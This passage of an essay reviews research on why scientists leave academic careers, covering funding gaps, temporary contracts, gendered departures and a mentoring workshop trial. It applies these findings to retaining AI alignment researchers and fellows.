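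People with secure posts leave far less often. *Automatically assembling a full census of an academic field* (2018) compared lists of computer science professors at 205 North American departments and found that 90.2% of those from 2011 were still there in 2017. That is an exit rate of 1.7% a year, which presumably includes some retirements. These professors had already won jobs that most researchers never get, so job security can't be the only reason they stayed.

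Publication records could also miss real departures from alignment, where much of the work never reaches a journal. A researcher who switches to making models more powerful may publish more than before.

### Doctoral students who change their minds

Among scientists who started in 2000, exit rates were highest in the second, third and fourth years after the first publication, when most were probably still working on a doctorate. Even these rates leave out many students who quit, because Kwiek and Szymula included only people with at least two published articles.

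Many students also finish the degree but no longer want an academic career. Roach and Sauermann (2017), in *The declining interest in an academic career*, surveyed 854 science and engineering students at 39 American universities in the first or second year of their doctorates and again three years later. They asked students how attractive they found an academic research career, leaving aside job availability. At the start, 80% found it attractive. Three years later, 55% of all the students still did, 25% had lost interest and 5% had become interested.

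An obvious explanation is that students discover how few academic posts there are. The answers don't fit it well:

| First survey to second survey | Stayed interested | Lost interest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of a faculty job for someone in their field | 49% to 34% | 49% to 29% |
| Interested in basic research | 92% to 92% | 87% to 53% |
| Interested in applied research | 93% to 93% | 94% to 84% |
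| Thought freedom at work important | 92% to 88% | 86% to 61% |
| Thought salary important | 79% to 80% | 78% to 80% |
| Average rating of own ability | 6.4 to 7.0 | 6.0 to 6.0 |

Both groups became more pessimistic about jobs by fairly similar amounts. The main differences were that the students who lost interest came to care less about basic research and freedom, and did not grow more confident in their ability. Their views on salary hardly changed. Roach and Sauermann conclude that many students leave academia because their own preferences change.

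This may understate the effect of a bad job market. A student who expects to fail may persuade himself that he never much wanted the job, which is hard to detect with a survey. Also, only 40% of the students answered the second survey, and the study did not include those who had dropped out in the meantime.

Alignment employers could find the table somewhat encouraging. Most of the students who had lost interest in academia (84%) were still interested in applied research, which many non-profits and companies could offer them. Computer science students were also less likely than most to lose interest in academia (15%), and 8% gained interest in it.

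People's plans also change more than these totals suggest. In *The National Longitudinal Study of Young Life Scientists*, 42 students intended to go into academic research when they began their doctorates, and 39 intended to when they graduated. But only 11 of those 39 had wanted it throughout, and 19 had shown little or no such intention at the start. The numbers are too small to establish how common each path is, but the study does suggest that an alignment programme should keep in touch with good people who say they are going elsewhere.

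### Temporary posts

Many researchers spend years in temporary jobs after the doctorate, and research careers have become much shorter. *Changing demographics of scientific careers*, by Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh, covers half a century of publications in astronomy, ecology and robotics. It took 35 years for half of the scientists who started in the 1960s to leave, but only five for half of those who started in the 2010s. By the formula above, the exit rate rose from about 2% a year to about 13%. Over the same period, the share of scientists who never led a publication grew from 25% to 60%.

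Some of these people, such as students who helped with one project and were named on the paper, probably never planned to stay. But the figures also fit the pattern in American biomedicine, where trainees far outnumber permanent posts.

Researchers who lead a paper early seem more likely to stay in research. *Mapping the gender attrition gap in academic psychology* (2025) followed 78,216 psychologists and found that early first-author papers were a better predictor of who would stay than collaborations or institutions were. Milojević and colleagues also found that productive beginners tended to last longer, but neither early output nor citations reliably predicted who would last. Even the best available predictor can be wrong about many individuals. It is also unclear whether leading a paper helps keep people in research or whether those who lead papers would have stayed anyway.

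People who combine several subjects face an additional risk. Enrico Berkes, Milojević and two colleagues studied 154,021 researchers with biomedical doctorates. Half of those whose early work was the most interdisciplinary had stopped publishing within about eight years, while it took more than 20 years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop. Perhaps no department saw the most interdisciplinary researchers as its own. A biologist or security engineer who moves into alignment could have the same trouble if she later looks for a university post.

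Some researchers stay despite insecure employment. *The career paths of researchers in long-term employment on short-term contracts* (Menard and Shinton, 2022) cites an estimate that a third of university researchers in the United Kingdom have been on temporary contracts for more than ten years. They would appear as retained on a survival curve, even if they spent the whole decade worrying about their next contract.

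A sudden increase in funding can also create temporary jobs faster than permanent ones. Italy put more than €11 billion into research through its pandemic recovery plan, partly to make scientists' jobs more stable. *Science's temporary workforce* (Paterlini, 2026) reports that many of the researchers hired under the plan say they face the same uncertainty as before, as the first contracts run out. Alignment donors have also increased their spending quickly, and fellowships are much easier to start than ten-year posts.

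### When the money arrives late

The best evidence on insecurity comes from administrative delays in American research grants. The NIH's standard grant, the R01, runs for four or five years, after which a laboratory can apply to renew it. Even approved renewals are sometimes paid late. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) compared laboratories with successful renewals that waited more than 30 days for the money with those that got it on time. More than a fifth of renewals were delayed this long. The team linked university payrolls to tax records, so it could see what happened to everyone in the laboratory, including technicians and students.

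In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap made staff 3 percentage points more likely to drop out of American employment, an increase of about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. The increase was 6.1 points for doctoral students and postdocs, while professors showed no effect. Most of the people who dropped out published less than before, and about half had apparently left the country. Those who stayed in American jobs after a gap earned 20% less than staff whose funding had continued.

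Laboratories with several R01s showed no effect, which makes the result more convincing. If late payment were just a sign of a weak laboratory, staff in those laboratories should have suffered too. The two groups of laboratories had also followed similar trends before the funding gap.

Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than gaps of one to three months, apparently because people with rent to pay can't wait long. One laboratory head told the team that a technician had looked for another job because of the uncertainty and left before the money came. Another said the constant worry about funding was very stressful.

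An alignment organisation with a single donor is like a laboratory with a single R01 grant. A donor who intends to renew a grant could prevent most of the harm from a funding gap by deciding three months before the old grant ends. If that is impossible, the donor could pay salaries in the meantime and subtract them from the new grant. This would cost almost nothing if the renewal goes through. If it doesn't, the donor loses a few months of salaries, but the staff have had time to look for other work in the field.

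### Pushed out or drawn away

People leave jobs because something drives them out, such as a bad manager, or because something better attracts them elsewhere. Spoon, LaBerge and colleagues separated these reasons among professors in *Gender and retention patterns among U.S. faculty* (2023), which combined employment records for 245,270 professors with a survey of more than 10,000 current and former ones (CU Boulder, *Harsh workplace climate is pushing women out of academia*, 2023).

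Women left at higher rates than men at every career stage. In a given year, female assistant professors were 6% more likely to leave than male assistant professors, and female full professors were 19% more likely to leave than their male peers. The yearly differences are small in absolute terms. If 3 in 100 male full professors left in a year, about 3.6 in 100 female full professors would.

Women and men differed more in their reasons for leaving than in how often they left. Women more often felt pushed out, while men more often felt drawn to a better job. What most commonly pushed women out was a harsh workplace climate, which includes harassment, dysfunctional leadership and a feeling of not belonging. Women and men were about equally likely to leave for the sake of their lives outside work, although many university programmes for women concentrate on that reason. According to Times Higher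 Education's *Hostile workplace climate pushing women out of academia*, professors at the least prestigious institutions had 27% higher odds of feeling pushed out and 48% lower odds of feeling drawn to something better.

A follow-up study, *Devaluation underlies gendered US faculty departures across disciplines and institutions* (Spoon, Mendy and colleagues, 2026), analysed 6,615 answers the professors had written in their own words about what needed to be different about their jobs. Among current professors, 38% of women and 16% of men described feeling devalued, meaning excluded, disrespected, mistreated or held to different standards. The gap in computer science was 18 percentage points, one of the smaller ones. Devaluation statistically accounted for most of the difference between men and women in leaving.

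The question itself favours complaints. Someone who left for twice the salary would still have to name something that was wrong with the old job. Only 14% of the professors whom the team contacted answered the survey, and they did so during the pandemic. But one check is reassuring. Spoon and colleagues looked up which of the current professors left in the two years after the survey. Of the women who did, 45% had already written about feeling devalued, compared with 14% of the men, so hindsight can't explain the difference. (The paper gives the number of leavers as 113 in one place and 139 in another.)

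Pushes and pulls also affect each other. Kwiek and Szymula cite work by White-Lewis and colleagues which suggests that outside offers matter less when people have little to complain about. They also cite an older argument by Ehrenberg and colleagues that the most productive people may leave where everyone earns about the same, because they feel underpaid, while the less productive may leave where salaries vary a lot. A non-profit with a flat pay scale could therefore lose its best researchers to AI companies, which can pay them much more. It probably can't match those offers, but it can address the complaints that may make researchers more likely to accept them.

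Alignment is a small field, so one bad relationship can do a lot of damage. A biologist who falls out with a supervisor can apply to hundreds of other laboratories, but someone working on a narrow alignment problem may know of only four or five teams, whose leaders probably know each other. She may decide that leaving the field is easier than staying and complaining.

### A two-day workshop

At least one cheap programme has reduced departures in a randomised trial. From 2004 to 2014, the American Economic Association ran six workshops for female assistant professors of economics at research universities. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) followed the 202 applicants who won a place by lottery and the 163 who did not.

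Each workshop lasted two days. The participants formed groups of four or five in the same research area, with one or two senior women as mentors. Everyone circulated a paper or grant proposal beforehand, and the group discussed each one for about an hour. The workshops also included panels on publishing, grants, teaching and how tenure works.

By 2018, four to fourteen years after the workshop, attending had raised the chance of holding a tenured or tenure-track job by 11 percentage points, against an average of 74%. That estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 22 points. Attending had also lowered the chance of having a job outside academia by 9.5 points, against an average of 23%, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. The workshop had no detectable effect on whether women had tenure at all, but more attendees had it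 at leading departments and fewer at unranked ones.

Workshop participants published about 1.6 more papers before tenure. Those papers and extra grants together explained between a third and a half of the increase in tenure rates at leading departments. The rest may have come from advice and contacts. Ginther and colleagues know of many women who stayed in touch for years after their workshop.

It is surprising that a two-day workshop did so much for women who already had good jobs. Many of them may have had few colleagues who shared both their subject and their situation. Some alignment researchers are similarly isolated because they work remotely or are the only person in their department who studies the subject. Fellowship programmes could easily adapt this model by holding a workshop a year after the fellowship, which would help people at a time when most programmes no longer follow up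 with them.

### How many fellows stay

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is still the largest count of alignment fellows. Roughly 80% of them were working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. That figure includes people who were still doing a fellowship, which makes it higher than it would be for alumni alone.

Clay could find only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is between a third and a half of all alumni. If he found half, the true share working in AI safety could be anywhere from 40%, if nobody he missed works in the field, to 90%, if all of them do. If he found a third, the range is 27% to 93%. The extremes are very unlikely, but a moderate bias is plausible. For example, if 60% of the people he missed work in AI safety, the overall share is around 70%. A commenter pointed out that people who have left the field have less reason to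 list a fellowship that their new employers won't recognise. Some senior researchers may also remove it to avoid messages from strangers, which would bias the figure the other way.

Converting the 80% into an annual exit rate also requires knowing when people finished. If they finished two years earlier on average, losses would be about 11% a year, and if four years earlier, about 5%. Some of those losses would be people who never found a post in the field, because posts are so scarce.

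Rapid growth makes such figures look better too. Suppose 20% of fellows leave in the first year after a programme, 10% of the rest in the second and 8% of the rest in the third, leaving 80%, 72% and 66%. A programme with 100 fellows in each of the last three years would find 73% of them still in the field. If it had grown from 50 fellows to 100 and then 350, it would find 77%, even though fellows were no more likely to stay. Programmes should therefore publish the share remaining after one, two and three years separately. Clay lists this among the questions his data could answer.

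Clay's most reliable figure is probably the 11% who took another fellowship afterwards, because he could see it in their profiles. The share was 20% at ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, and only 7% at MATS. Clay thought the average looked inefficient. One commenter compared it to students doing several internships, and another wondered how many of these fellows mainly needed the money. All three could be right about different people. A second fellowship can give someone time to finish a good project, but a third or fourth would look much like the temporary posts in which many scientists spend their thirties.

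### What counts as staying in alignment

A researcher can leave an employer, leave alignment for other work on AI, or leave AI altogether. Most records show only one of these moves, and people disagree about which ones are losses.

| Move | Leaves employer | Leaves alignment | Leaves AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a non-profit to an AI company's alignment team | Yes | No | No |
| From a company's alignment team to its product team | No | Yes | No |
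| From alignment research to AI policy in government | Yes | Yes | No |
| From a fellowship to a job at a bank | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second move is the hardest to detect, because the person's employer stays the same and the job title may too. It also matters most to people who worry about capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni work on capabilities. That is higher than Clay's 4.5%, but it covers one programme and isn't limited to the leading companies. The MATS alumni survey doesn't help much here, because its table lists most respondents at both an AI safety organisation and a leading AI company.

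People also disagree about whether to count jobs on the companies' own safety teams as retention. The case for doing so is that these researchers do alignment work, often with more computing power and better access to new models than they could get elsewhere. If they find a way to make a model more honest, their employer can put it into a product within months. Counting them as lost would also exclude many of the field's most experienced people.

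The case against is that these companies build the systems that create the risk. A good safety team may help its employer attract staff, reassure governments and sell more capable models. Its members may be unable to publish what they find, and a manager can move them to other work. Some critics think a programme that mainly supplies these companies with researchers could do more harm than good.

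The disagreement depends mostly on what would happen without these researchers. A strong safety team probably makes a company's models less dangerous if the company would build the same models anyway, but that may not be true if the team's work lets the company build or release models sooner. It also depends on whether the company acts on its safety team's warnings when doing so costs money, and people's job titles aren't enough to settle either question.

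Programmes can still report figures that both sides can use by breaking them down by type of job. Suppose that of 100 alumni, 50 do alignment research outside the leading companies, 25 do it inside them, 5 work on capabilities and 20 have left AI. Retention is 50% excluding the companies, 75% including their safety teams and 80% including every job in AI. A programme that publishes only the 80% hides the difference that its critics care about most.

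### What keeping people is worth

If the exit rate stays constant, the average career length in years is about 1 divided by the annual exit rate. An exit rate of 10% gives an average career of ten years, and 7% gives about 14. In the long run, cutting the rate from 10% to 7% would therefore increase research output as much as recruiting 43% more people.

The benefit is much smaller if only the next few years matter. Over five years, 100 new researchers would do about 410 years of work at the higher exit rate and 435 at the lower one, a gain of 6%. The effect on supervision would be larger, because after four years 75 of the 100 would still be in the field and ready to teach others, instead of 66. Keeping people also leaves fewer vacancies for newcomers, so it helps most where experience is hard to replace.

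Preventing funding gaps is the best-supported remedy, because it is simple and the evidence for it comes from a good natural experiment. Longer grants should also help, since they leave fewer chances for a gap, but Tham and colleagues did not test them. The randomised trial of the workshop for economists supports giving people mentors and peers after they start a job, though its result was imprecise. The evidence for better supervision, from the Dutch study of economics students and their supervisors, is weaker.

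The case for offering people a clear next post is more indirect. Professors with secure jobs leave much less often than other scientists, but they are also a highly selected group. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* concludes that prestigious postdoctoral fellowships helped keep people in independent research. It also warns against estimating their effect by comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff score, partly because agency staff also work to pick the right candidates. People who run alignment fellowships could at least tell fellows by the midpoint whether an extension or a job is likely, so that they can look elsewhere while still being paid.

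The surveys suggest that a fair working climate helps retention, but they don't show which changes would work. A fair climate is worth having anyway, and small organisations could begin by giving junior staff someone other than their supervisor to complain to, and by asking everyone who leaves what would have made them stay. An outsider should ask them again a year later, when they no longer need a reference.

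Alignment programmes could test some of this themselves. Suppose that 70% of fellows would normally still be in the field after three years, and that a two-day workshop held one year after the fellowship might raise this to 80%. A reliable trial would need about 300 fellows who were offered the workshop and 300 who were not. That is too many for one programme, but several could pool their fellows and assign workshop places by lottery.
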